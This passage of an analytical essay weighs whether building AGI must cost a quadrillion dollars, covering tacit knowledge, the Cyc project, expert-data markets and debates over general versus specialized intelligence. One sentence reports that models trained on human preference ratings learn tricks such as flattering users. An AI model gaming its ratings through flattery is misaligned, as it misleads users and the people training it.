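Another objection is that the work AGI would have to do may not get cheaper as quickly as answering short test questions. An agent that spends a month on a project uses far more computation than one that answers a science question, and early mistakes can waste the work that follows. If longer tasks raise the cost faster than progress lowers it, AGI could remain more expensive than people for the longest jobs. The best evidence on prices cannot rule this out, because only one of the three tests, SWE-bench Verified,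 resembles a job, and it has the least data.

If spending stopped growing, AGI would probably arrive later without costing more, because chips and methods could still improve. Cotra's middle neural network anchor would have cost $300 quadrillion at 2020 prices. If only chips improved, at 1.49-fold a year, that price would fall to $100 billion in about 37 years. If methods also improved 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 11 years.

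## Whether the knowledge of billions of people must be collected

The largest item in Mahoney's quadrillion-dollar estimate is the time people would spend telling machines what they know. Cheaper chips would not reduce it, but if machines can get most of that knowledge another way, most of the estimated cost would be unnecessary.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The best argument for Mahoney's premise is that much of what makes a worker useful is not written down anywhere. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", a 1945 essay against central planning. Planners could get scientific knowledge from experts, he argued, but an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. No ministry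 could collect such facts, because they change every day and millions of people each know a few of them.

In one respect this makes the problem worse than Mahoney assumed. In his calculation, each person passes on what they know once, but the shipper's knowledge would be out of date before he finished dictating it. Somebody would have to keep collecting knowledge for as long as the machines worked.

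The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that people can't put some of their knowledge into words, and he called this knowledge tacit. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling, along a curve that depends on their speed and how far they lean. Hardly any of them could state this rule, and memorizing it would not teach anyone to ride. A nurse who can see that a patient is about to get worse may be relying on similar knowledge.

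In late 2023 the journalist Timothy Lee applied Hayek's argument to AI in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI. He argued that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not interchangeable. A chip can work on French literature one day and rockets the next, but knowing a lot about French literature does not help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expected rocket companies to make the best AI for designing rockets, or at least to help make it. He also stressed that some knowledge does not exist until somebody runs an experiment. For example, Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb.

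Lee was arguing that no single AI could take over the world, not estimating what AGI would cost. His essay supports Mahoney's view that useful knowledge is spread among millions of people and organizations, but that doesn't mean the builders need a gigabit from each of them. One of Lee's own examples suggests they don't. He says that a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after twenty textbooks will learn little from another 180, because they mostly cover what she already knows. Interviewing another 180 physicists would probably add little for the same reason.

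It is hard to measure how much of a worker's knowledge no one else has. According to the consultancy Sauce Technologies, a survey of more than 1,000 American workers showed that 42% of what a company's best employee knows exists only in that person's head. The survey came from YouGov and Panopto, a company that sells software for recording what employees know. If 42% of everyone's gigabit were unique, collecting only that part would cost $420 trillion.

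But the survey was about knowledge of a job, and most of a person's gigabit is language, common sense and general education. Suppose explaining everything specific to one job would take three months of full-time talking, or 500 hours. At ten bits a second, that is 18 million bits, less than 2% of a gigabit. If 42% of that knowledge existed nowhere else, each worker would need about 210 hours to pass it on. At $5 an hour, this would cost about $3.5 trillion for 3.3 billion workers.

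### Writing common sense by hand

The longest attempt to collect unwritten knowledge began in 1984, when the computer scientist Doug Lenat started the Cyc project to give a computer common sense. Lenat (1995) lists examples such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader knows them, and Lenat thought that saying them to someone would probably be confusing or insulting.

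*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus, describes how the team worked. An employee took a random piece of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. For example, in a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", they know it refers to the barn. The employee would note that horses have heads and barns don't, generalize the first fact to "animals have heads", and translate it into formal logic. Software then pointed out anything in Cyc that seemed to contradict the new statement.

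Generalizing saved the Cyc team a lot of work. Cyc had to distinguish every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as a moose and a mouse, which would have taken around 100 million separate facts. The team instead entered the standard biological classification and one rule stating that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that generalizations like this reduced the work from a trillion person-hours to a few million. Mahoney's calculation comes to 200 trillion person-hours.

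The table shows how the project grew. The early estimate and the 2017 figures come from the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2024), the 1995 figures from the abstract of Lenat's progress report, *CYC*, and the latest figures from Yuxi Liu's obituary of the project, *Cyc*.

| Date | Work | Assertions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate of the whole job | 350 person-years | 250,000 | Not given |
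| 1995 | 100 person-years | About 1 million | Not given |
| 2017 | About 1,000 person-years | 21 million | $120 million |
| 2025 | 2,000 person-years | 30 million | $200 million |

The last two rows probably count work differently, since a team of about fifty could not have done another 1,000 person-years of work in eight years. Either way, by 1995 the team had entered four times as many facts as the early estimate called for, with less than a third of the labour, and was still far from finished.

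According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and then by running its own experiments. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported that the system was ready for commercial use after 31 years. But the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was so secretive that outsiders can't easily tell whether the main problem was the facts or the software that reasoned with them.

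The 30 million assertions cost $200 million, or about $7 each. If the average assertion is as long as "You have to be awake to eat", roughly 30 characters, the whole collection contains around a billion bits. Mahoney attributes the same amount to one person, and dictating it would cost $139,000. Entering knowledge by hand in formal logic therefore cost about 1,400 times as much as dictating it would have, although some of the $200 million paid for software.

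More staff would not have solved the problem. Cycorp tried larger teams and generally found that total output fell, because the work became less coherent and the chains of command grew longer.

Cyc, which Mahoney had himself cited as a failure, is good evidence against paying for knowledge one fact at a time. But it does little to show that the knowledge must come from billions of people. Everybody has common sense, so fifty people could write it down without asking everyone else.

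### Reading instead of asking

Ben Goertzel objected to Mahoney's argument in February 2019, in a mailing-list discussion called *The future of AGI*. He pointed out that face recognition programs had learned much faster than anyone can talk, by taking in many photos at once. Once AI could handle language well enough, he said, it would learn by reading the Web, and nobody would have to type the knowledge in.

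Goertzel was right about this. Language models have learned much of the common sense that Lenat thought was missing from books. People rarely state that horses have manes or that barns have roofs, but they mention a horse's mane or the roof of a barn often enough for a model to learn which word is likely to follow. Lenat and Marcus objected in 2023 that language models still struggled with most of the sixteen abilities they considered necessary for trustworthy AI, such as explaining the reasons for an answer. Their objection concerns how reliably models use the knowledge they have learned, and it doesn't make that knowledge more expensive to acquire.

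Copying text costs almost nothing. The Wikipedia text in Mahoney's benchmark contains roughly a gigabit of information, and anyone can download it for free.

The right to use text can cost far more than dictation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about half a million pirated books, or around $3,000 a book. At that price, a gigabit of novels would cost about $6 million. But a developer needs only one copy of each book, so the settlement was less than a fifth of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter.

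A more serious objection is that developers could run out of text. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text to train on, and Lee wrote that models would reach this limit around 2026 if they kept growing at the same rate. He added that the limit might not matter much, because one study had found that models could be trained on the same text up to four times with little loss.

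Developers have since gone well past 9 trillion words. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. It reached that total partly by including 119 languages and text written by other models. In 2024 Epoch AI published a much higher estimate of the stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, though much of it is lower quality. Public text could still run short within a few years, and it doesn't contain the knowledge that people have never published.

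The size of these collections is also the best evidence of how much people's knowledge overlaps. At one bit per character, Qwen3's 27 trillion words contain about 150 trillion bits, which is enough for 150,000 people at Mahoney's figure of one gigabit each. His total is 7.2 billion gigabits. If people had as little knowledge in common as that total implies, a model trained on all of Qwen3's collection would have about 0.002% of humanity's knowledge and be useless for most work. But models trained on collections of roughly this size can write contracts, find faults in software and answer graduate-level science questions. Most of the knowledge needed for such work must therefore be in a tiny fraction of the bits that Mahoney wanted to collect.

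This argument is much weaker for jobs that people rarely write about, or that depend on touch and movement. But even in these jobs, knowledge can be passed on without speech. A camera can record millions of bits a second while a roofer works, although most of them will be useless to a robot. A simulated robot can learn to balance by falling over thousands of times. Neither method requires the roofer to explain what he is doing, so tacit knowledge is a greater obstacle to dictation than to machine learning.

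### Learning a particular job

A model can learn bookkeeping from public text, but not which of a firm's customers pay late. Human bookkeepers learn that on the job. Employers often replace workers, and the newcomers usually become useful within weeks or months, even though the people who left didn't spend fourteen years dictating what they knew. For the local knowledge in the world's 3.3 billion jobs to cost a quadrillion dollars, learning each job would have to cost about $300,000, which is more than eight years of an average worker's output.

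Current models are worse at learning on the job than people. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so if someone corrects its mistake on Monday, it may make the same mistake on Tuesday. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Developers could keep adjusting the parameters as the model works, but changes that help with new material tend to damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training also usually takes many examples to teach a model something that a person would remember after being told once.

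Developers can give a model information by including it in the text the model reads before it answers. Some models accept a million tokens at a time, or about 750,000 words, which is as much as a person could say in 83 hours. Reading that much text costs a few dollars at typical prices. However, models use very long texts less reliably than short ones, and they have to reread the text for each new task unless the computer stores the results. A model can also keep notes and search them later, but this works well only if it writes down what it will need.

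A company can go further and train its own copy of an open-weight model, as Foody (2026) recommends in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI. He argues that professional work takes two kinds of knowledge that no model starts with: how people do a task, and how a specific company does it. He writes that an agent that lacks either will fail in real use. Mercor tests models on a company's actual work and then works out where more training or practice would help.

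Foody has a financial interest in this view, because Mercor sells the tests and the training data. But companies would have little reason to pay for either if models could learn a new workplace as easily as a new employee does. At the end of 2026, continual learning is at best partly solved.

Even so, a model can learn a lot about a workplace from its records. In 2024, experienced staff at Anthropic were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later it was answering 30,000 a month, and one person who used to answer them found that he was getting 80% fewer questions. Software companies write down far more than most employers, so a model would probably learn less from the records of a restaurant or a building firm.

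If agents learn on the job, nobody will have to collect the world's local knowledge in one place. Hayek thought an economy should rely on "the man on the spot", and an agent working inside a shipping company could fill that role, learning about half-empty steamers as the information arrived. The agent would make mistakes that staff would have to spend time correcting, but the company could keep the knowledge to itself, as Lee expects companies to do.

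### What developers pay for expertise

AI developers already buy knowledge from people, and buy more every year. At first they mostly paid people to say which of two chatbot answers was better. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article from late 2025, explains that this is a crude signal because models easily learn simple tricks, such as telling users they have made an excellent point. Developers now also pay lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write difficult questions, good answers and detailed marking schemes.

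They also buy training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring in which a model practises a skill. An environment for bookkeeping might include a copy of an accounting program, the records of an invented company and an instruction to reconcile the March accounts. The model tries the task many times, a program checks the final figures, and training makes the choices that led to correct results more likely.

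With this method, the developer has to buy much less information from experts. An expert only has to specify the task and what counts as a good result, rather than explain everything they know, and the model can work out how to do the task by itself. Experts can often provide this information even when their skill is tacit, because recognizing good work is easier than explaining how to do it. The method is less useful where nobody can score the result automatically or where, as in running a company, it takes years to find out whether a decision was right.

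Mercor is one of the largest sellers. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reports that it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, puts revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year by June and says Mercor expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts.

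Its main competitors are of similar size. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million, according to *Feeding the machine*. Futurum Group's *Mercor's Acquisition of Deeptune* gives a later figure of $1.13 billion for Scale and a market share of 7.6%, which implies a total market of about $15 billion. This market includes other data services, so spending on expert knowledge must be smaller. The best available figure for environments is the more than $1 billion that Anthropic was reportedly considering spending, according to AllMind's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*.

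The table compares these sums with the reconstructed cost of collecting one person's knowledge.

| Spending | Amount | Number of people's knowledge it would buy at $139,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | 4,400 |
| Surge AI's revenue, 2024 | Over $1 billion | 7,200 |
| Anthropic's possible spending on environments | Over $1 billion | 7,200 |
| Mercor's expected annual rate, end of 2026 | $2.8 billion | 20,000 |
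| Whole market implied by Scale AI's share | $15 billion | 108,000 |

Even the whole market's spending would buy the knowledge of only about one person in 75,000. Each expert also contributes very little by Mahoney's standard. Mercor says it has more than five million experts. Two thirds of its revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $410 million, an average of $82 per expert. At around $30 an hour, the rate that *Feeding the machine* reports for Surge, that would pay for less than three hours of work, compared with the 27,800 hours that Mahoney's calculation requires.

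Someone who agrees with Mahoney could reply that developers are still buying skills one at a time and have given most jobs little attention so far. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* supports this view. It compared 29 public tests, in which AI agents carry out realistic work, with the US government's list of 18,797 job tasks. The tests covered only 924 of the tasks, and Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage was better in occupations with large total wages. For example, lawyers' tasks were well covered, while those of legal secretaries hardly appeared.

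Mercor calls these results provisional, and they probably understate coverage, because the researchers left out tests that current models find easy and no list of 29 tests could be complete. The map also shows where tests exist, not what models can do. A model that drafts contracts well may be able to do much of a legal secretary's work without special training, depending on how far training in one skill improves others.

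Suppose, though, that training in one skill never helped with another, and developers had to pay for training on each of the 18,797 tasks separately. If each task cost $1 billion, the amount Anthropic reportedly considered spending on environments for many tasks, the total would be about $19 trillion. To reach a quadrillion dollars, each task would have to cost $53 billion. Some tasks are very broad, and one covers preparing wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. But even if each task were a thousand separate skills, each skill would have to cost $53 million for the total to reach a quadrillion.

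The other reading of the market is that a few billion dollars pays for skills that people use everywhere. A developer pays once for each skill, however many people have it. It can buy good examples of accounting work, for instance, and use them to train a single model for all the world's accountants. Sellers can also supply the same material to several developers. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes ready-made datasets, each condensing thousands of hours of expert reasoning.

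This reading fits the figures better, although Mahoney is right that demand for human knowledge has not gone away. In late November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and hoped to attract Chinese developers. Foody expects demand for specialized knowledge to keep growing as models improve. Mercor forecasts that makers of foundation models will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as other companies pay to adapt models to their own work. Those companies would be buying the local knowledge that Hayek described, and they might have to keep buying it as their businesses changed. If such spending eventually rose to 1% of today's world output a year, about eighty times the whole market now, it would still take more than 800 years to total a quadrillion dollars.

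## One engineering problem or many separate tasks

Without Mahoney's figures for human knowledge, one could argue more simply that AGI must be enormously expensive because people do thousands of different kinds of work, someone would have to teach a machine each one, and the costs would add up. Whether this is right depends on an old disagreement about what intelligence is.

On one view, intelligence is mainly a general method of learning and solving problems. The method may be very hard to find, but a machine that had it could learn most human abilities from data and practice. On the other view, no such method exists, or none that achieves much by itself. "Intelligence" is then a name for thousands of separate skills, which engineers would have to build one at a time.

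R. M. Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, described this choice in 1958. Friedberg wrote that if people want a machine to translate languages or practise a profession, they must either turn these activities into an exact science or develop a machine "that can do things without being told precisely how" (quoted in Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*).

A simple formula shows what is at stake:

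*total cost = F + n × c*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of developing whatever all the tasks share, *n* is the number of tasks, and *c* is the average cost of adding one. Suppose *F* is $500 billion and there are 20,000 tasks, slightly more than the US government's list of job tasks contains. If each costs $1 million to add, the total is $520 billion, nearly all of it fixed cost. If each costs $50 billion, the total is about a quadrillion dollars, and the fixed cost hardly matters. Both sides can agree that there are many tasks, but they disagree about the average cost of adding one.

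### The case for many separate skills

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known account of a mind without a general method. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a chapter of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought that a mind was made up of many small processes, or agents, none of them intelligent, and that people cope well because they have many imperfect methods and can switch to another when one fails.

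According to a biography from the Academy of Achievement, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert thought this diversity was necessary because different tasks require fundamentally different mechanisms. *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) opens with a passage that attributes the brain's functions to "thousands of different, specialized sub-systems" and warns against looking for one unifying idea the way particle physicists do.

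If Minsky was right, the cost could grow even faster than the number of skills. In the book's *Prologue*, he suggests that much of the mind's power comes from the messy ways its agents connect. A thousand agents form about 500,000 possible pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million. If engineers had to work on even a small share of these connections, that work could cost more than building the agents.

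But Minsky was explaining how minds work, not what it would cost to build one. He also wrote that each person develops many methods of their own, on top of those evolution provided. A child does this without an engineer designing each method, so a machine might too.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view from the history of technology, in a long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and later, and the transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. They argued about whether one small team's AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, not about cost, but much of their disagreement was over whether intelligence depends on a few insights or on a vast number of details.

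Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture (its general structure) from its content (the facts, routines and strategies it contains), and thought content mattered far more. He compared a mind to New York. Planners could build a city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from all the people in it doing particular things. When Yudkowsky pointed to his own head and spoke of the algorithm running there, Hanson replied that there were millions of algorithms in it. He compared intelligence to "betterness", a name for a vast range of things that people care about.

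Hanson's main evidence was that most innovation consists of many small improvements. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse, video conferencing and a working system of linked documents to the public in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that people could use computers to build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that building good tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

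He also cited Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat that could modify itself. Its improvement slowed after a while, and Lenat concluded that it knew too little, which led him to start Cyc. Both examples support Hanson's claim that a good design is not enough. They are weaker evidence about cost, because people had to work out Engelbart's small insights and enter Cyc's facts by hand. A machine that learned such details for itself would not need people to do this.

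Hanson himself described how engineers could copy a mind's content without rebuilding it piece by piece, by scanning a person's brain and running a model of it on a computer. An almost accurate model would be useless, but a good enough one would have all the person's skills at once. This might be extremely expensive, but the cost would not depend on how many skills the person had. Even a mind made of millions of algorithms could therefore be copied in a single engineering project.

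Hanson did not change his mind about sudden self-improvement. The description of a podcast episode, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), summarizes one of his arguments, which is that companies are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly.

### Many measures of intelligence

Mahoney says that intelligence is not a point on a line, meaning that no single score can show whether a computer or a person is more intelligent.

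The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* replies with a parody called "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which argues that no machine can be larger than a person because "largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, and people differ on all of them. The post accepts that intelligence has many sides, which makes it hard to say exactly when a machine reaches human level, but it predicts that at some point people will no longer be able to find ways in which AI is less capable than they are. One reader disagreed, expecting even very capable systems to keep doing some things badly, as clever people do.

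Whoever is right about that, one project can raise many measures at once, so each measure doesn't necessarily need its own. Making a ship's hull longer, for example, usually makes it heavier and roomier too.

Chollet makes a similar point about physical fitness. People who do well in one sport tend to do well in others, partly because abilities such as lung capacity help in many of them. Someone who trains for a marathon will probably also become a better swimmer. If mental skills also share foundations, improving those foundations would improve many skills at once.

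### A collection of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that AI would consist of many systems but did not think people would have to build each one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating languages, proving theorems and designing aircraft. Each large service would use narrower ones, and he expected the result to be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

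One of these services would be developing new services. In the slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". A collection of specialized systems that could not do tax law, for example, would count as generally intelligent if it could produce a system that could. The number of tasks could be enormous, but automation would keep reducing the cost of adding another.

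Drexler also separated learning a skill from using it. People must learn and work with the same brain, and they pass skills on by teaching. AI developers can pool the experience of many copies of a system and use it to train a better version for all of them. In the formula, *n* is therefore the number of different skills, not the number of workers who use them.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler compared his report with what had happened. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single technology, the large language model, could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He had argued against building a single general system partly because it would have to contain many different functions. He conceded that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

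Drexler also noted that developers still adapt general models to particular tasks through further training or instructions. He thinks generality makes this adaptation easier. If so, money spent on a general system also makes specialized ones cheaper.

### The case for a single problem

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that intelligence was more like a car than a city, in that it is a machine with a particular design that does a particular kind of work. He guessed that building an artificial one would take about ten more major insights, and certainly not a thousand. He admitted that this was largely intuition, based on reading about what cognitive scientists did and didn't understand. On his view, most of the difficulty is in work that only has to be done once.

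Yudkowsky's best evidence is the human brain. He said that at least 90% of the human genome's 750 megabytes was almost certainly junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, to describe the whole body, so the plan for the brain must be shorter still. The plan is nearly the same in everyone, and it is smaller than the gigabit that Mahoney attributes to one person's knowledge.

A plan that short cannot contain separate instructions for bookkeeping, roofing and chemistry, none of which existed when the brain evolved. An accountant and a roofer have the same kinds of brain areas, and each could probably have learned the other's trade. Yudkowsky also pointed out that one species does chemistry, law and engineering, instead of twenty species each becoming good at a different kind of thinking. Chimpanzees do no science, though their brains have almost exactly the same areas as ours.

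Hanson replied that people pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because language let them share what they learned and build on it. That may well explain why humans came to dominate the planet. But culture only helps a brain that can learn what others discovered, and the human brain can learn trades that no ancestor practised. Hanson's explanation is a reason to give more weight to accumulated knowledge, but it doesn't show that each skill needs its own mechanism.

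The argument from the genome has a weakness too, because even a short plan may take a huge amount of computation to find. Cotra's evolution anchor puts the computation evolution used to find the human genome at 10⁴¹ FLOP. The brain is proof that a compact general learner can exist, but it doesn't show that a company could afford to discover one. People also spend about twenty years in childhood and education before they can do most professional work, so even a good general learner needs a lot of teaching.

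Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing about this when they discussed the staff of Jane Street, the trading firm that hosted the debate. Hanson said employees were useful because they had learned a particular job, not just because they were clever. Yudkowsky answered that the firm had first needed clever people and then taught them the job. Hanson's point was about *c* in the formula, and Yudkowsky's was about *F*.

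### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, used the history of AI to argue for general methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he wrote that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This usually helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and simpler methods that used more computation did much better.

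In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching huge numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s, speech recognition programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost a competition to statistical programs that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once told programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but modern systems learn what to look for.

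Sutton agreed with Minsky and Hanson that the contents of minds are extremely complex, and he thought engineers should therefore stop trying to build them in. He argued that they should build in only methods that can discover this complexity, because "we want AI agents that can discover like we can". If he is right, much of the cost of adding a skill comes from computation, which has been getting cheaper quickly.

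Hanson had noticed part of this pattern in 2011, when he wrote that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. He took this as evidence that new architectures contributed little to those successes. Sutton pointed out that the successful old methods were all general.

Sutton's examples do not settle the question of cost, however, because the chess and speech programs could each do only one of these tasks. They show that computation can replace human expertise within a task, but not that learning one task makes the next one cheaper. Games are also unusually easy to learn by practice, because the rules are exact and the result is always clear.

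### One machine with many parts

Yudkowsky sounded much more like Minsky nine years before the 2011 debate. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple idea would explain everything about intelligence, and blamed much of the field's past failure on the search for a single essence.

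This is consistent with his later position because he thought the parts had general uses. He wrote that the heart is not a specialized organ for running down prey, since it supplies the whole body with oxygen and an animal without one dies. Similarly, the parts of a mind that store memories, process images or form concepts are used in many trades, including both accounting and roofing.

Yudkowsky also explained why people share these parts. If an eye needed five independent genes, each present in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have all five (0.2⁵). Evolution can build a complicated organ only if nearly everyone already has most of the genes for it, so the complicated parts of the brain must be almost universal and the differences between people comparatively small.

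Intelligence could therefore have many parts and still be one engineering problem. A car has thousands of parts, but nobody has to design a new car for each destination. Designing the parts of a mind and getting them to work together would be a fixed cost. That cost could be very large, and Yudkowsky warned that AI is always harder than it looks. But if the same parts served every task, the cost would not grow much with the number of tasks.

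He may have overestimated how much of this design people would have to do themselves. In 2002 he thought researchers could train neural networks on many kinds of problem, but that the networks were not generally intelligent and were no substitute for a complete mind. Language models, which are neural networks, can now do much more than his description suggested.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

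François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that both traditional views of the human mind, as a set of special-purpose programs or as a blank slate, were probably wrong. His distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire skills efficiently is more useful for estimating costs.

According to Chollet, developers can give a system a skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of training data. Neither method shows that the system could learn anything else. People use planning, memory and learning to play chess, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without most of these abilities. Many researchers had expected that a machine would need them to become champion. Chollet concludes that the intelligence involved was that of the engineers, who could have gone on to write a different program.

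He gives a more recent example of a skill that took a lot of data to learn. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. That is about 40,000 times as much as a person gets from 10,000 hours of practice, which is a little over one year of continuous play. The system beat top human players, but some members of the public found reliable ways to win within days of getting to play against it. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

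Chollet's distinction explains why Hanson and Yudkowsky were often arguing about different things. Hanson was mostly describing the vast, detailed skills and knowledge of a capable mind, while Yudkowsky was mostly describing the process that produces them, which could be fairly compact. Even Hanson's comparison with New York allows for both. The city is the result of countless details, but nobody had to design them all, because people chose for themselves where to live, what to build and whom to trade with.

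In the formula, *c* depends largely on how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system that learns a new job from a few examples can add it cheaply, while one that needs millions may not. Even with a single general method, AGI could therefore be expensive if the method needed as much data for every job as OpenAI Five needed for one game.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had this problem. It could reach almost any level of skill, but only if trained on examples of nearly every situation it would encounter. He cited work in which 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a system to drive.

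Data can be cheap, though, when a task can be simulated. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of simulated games in about ten months. Learning to drive on real roads would be much slower and more expensive, because mistakes have consequences and nobody can repeat the experience thousands of times.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. A developer estimating costs doesn't need to settle that question, because the costs depend on how efficiently the system learns, whether or not people call that intelligence.

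General methods can be useful for almost all of people's work, although a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, seems to rule them out. The theorem states that no method of solving problems beats any other when the results are averaged over every possible problem. For each problem where a method's guesses help, there is another where the same guesses do harm. That average includes problems from worlds where you can't predict the future from the past. People's work all takes place in one world, with the same physics, mathematics and human customers, so methods can exploit regularities that its tasks share.

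Chollet points out that human bodies are general in the same limited sense. They evolved largely for life on the East African savanna, yet people can climb Everest and swim across lakes. They could not survive on Venus. AGI would not need to be more universal than that.

### From many tasks to a quadrillion dollars

The argument that many tasks make AGI enormously expensive needs four premises:

1. Human work involves a very large number of different skills.
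2. No general method can acquire most of these skills, so each needs its own mechanism.
3. Learning one skill does little to make the next one cheaper.
4. Adding a skill costs tens of billions of dollars on average.

If learning is general, skills do not each need their own mechanism. There is then much less reason to expect every new skill to cost as much as the last, so the large number of skills does not by itself imply a huge total cost. Each new skill could still cost as much as the last if the general method were bad at applying what it learned in one field to another.

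Even modest savings would make a large difference. The table illustrates this for 20,000 skills, assuming that the first costs $50 billion and that the cost of the next skill falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of skills already learned doubles. The figures are not estimates, and they leave out the fixed cost.

| Saving with each doubling | Cost of the last skill | Total |
|---|---|---|
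| None | $50 billion | $1 quadrillion |
| 10% | $11 billion | $260 trillion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $61 trillion |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $520 billion |

A 10% saving removes about three quarters of the bill. With a 50% saving, the total is less than the largest American cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. A 20% saving still leaves about half a year of world output, so showing that learning is general is not enough to show that one company could afford the work. But the table starts from a very high price, chosen to make the total a quadrillion dollars before any saving. If the first skill cost $1 billion, a 20% saving would bring the total to $1.2 trillion.

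The saving will probably vary between kinds of work. Learning to draft leases should make it much cheaper to learn to draft wills, because both use the same language and many of the same legal ideas. It would probably do little to help a robot learn to lay a roof.

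## What current models show about generality

Researchers have run hundreds of language models on the same tests, so they can partly measure whether learning one skill makes the next one easier to learn. If the models that are best at law also tend to be best at chemistry and programming, those abilities may have a common source. Psychologists have studied people this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed the *g* factor.

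### One common factor

A researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The next step is to calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates, and then to find the weighted average of all the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This average is the first principal component, or loosely the "general factor". If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation it explains is

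*share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K*

With five unrelated tests, *r* is 0 and the share is only 20%. If every pair correlates at 0.875, the share is 90%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a general factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. In people, the general factor typically explains 40–60%.

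Larger collections of models or tests give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 66% in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). It was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used difficult recent benchmarks. Many of those scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in from similar models.

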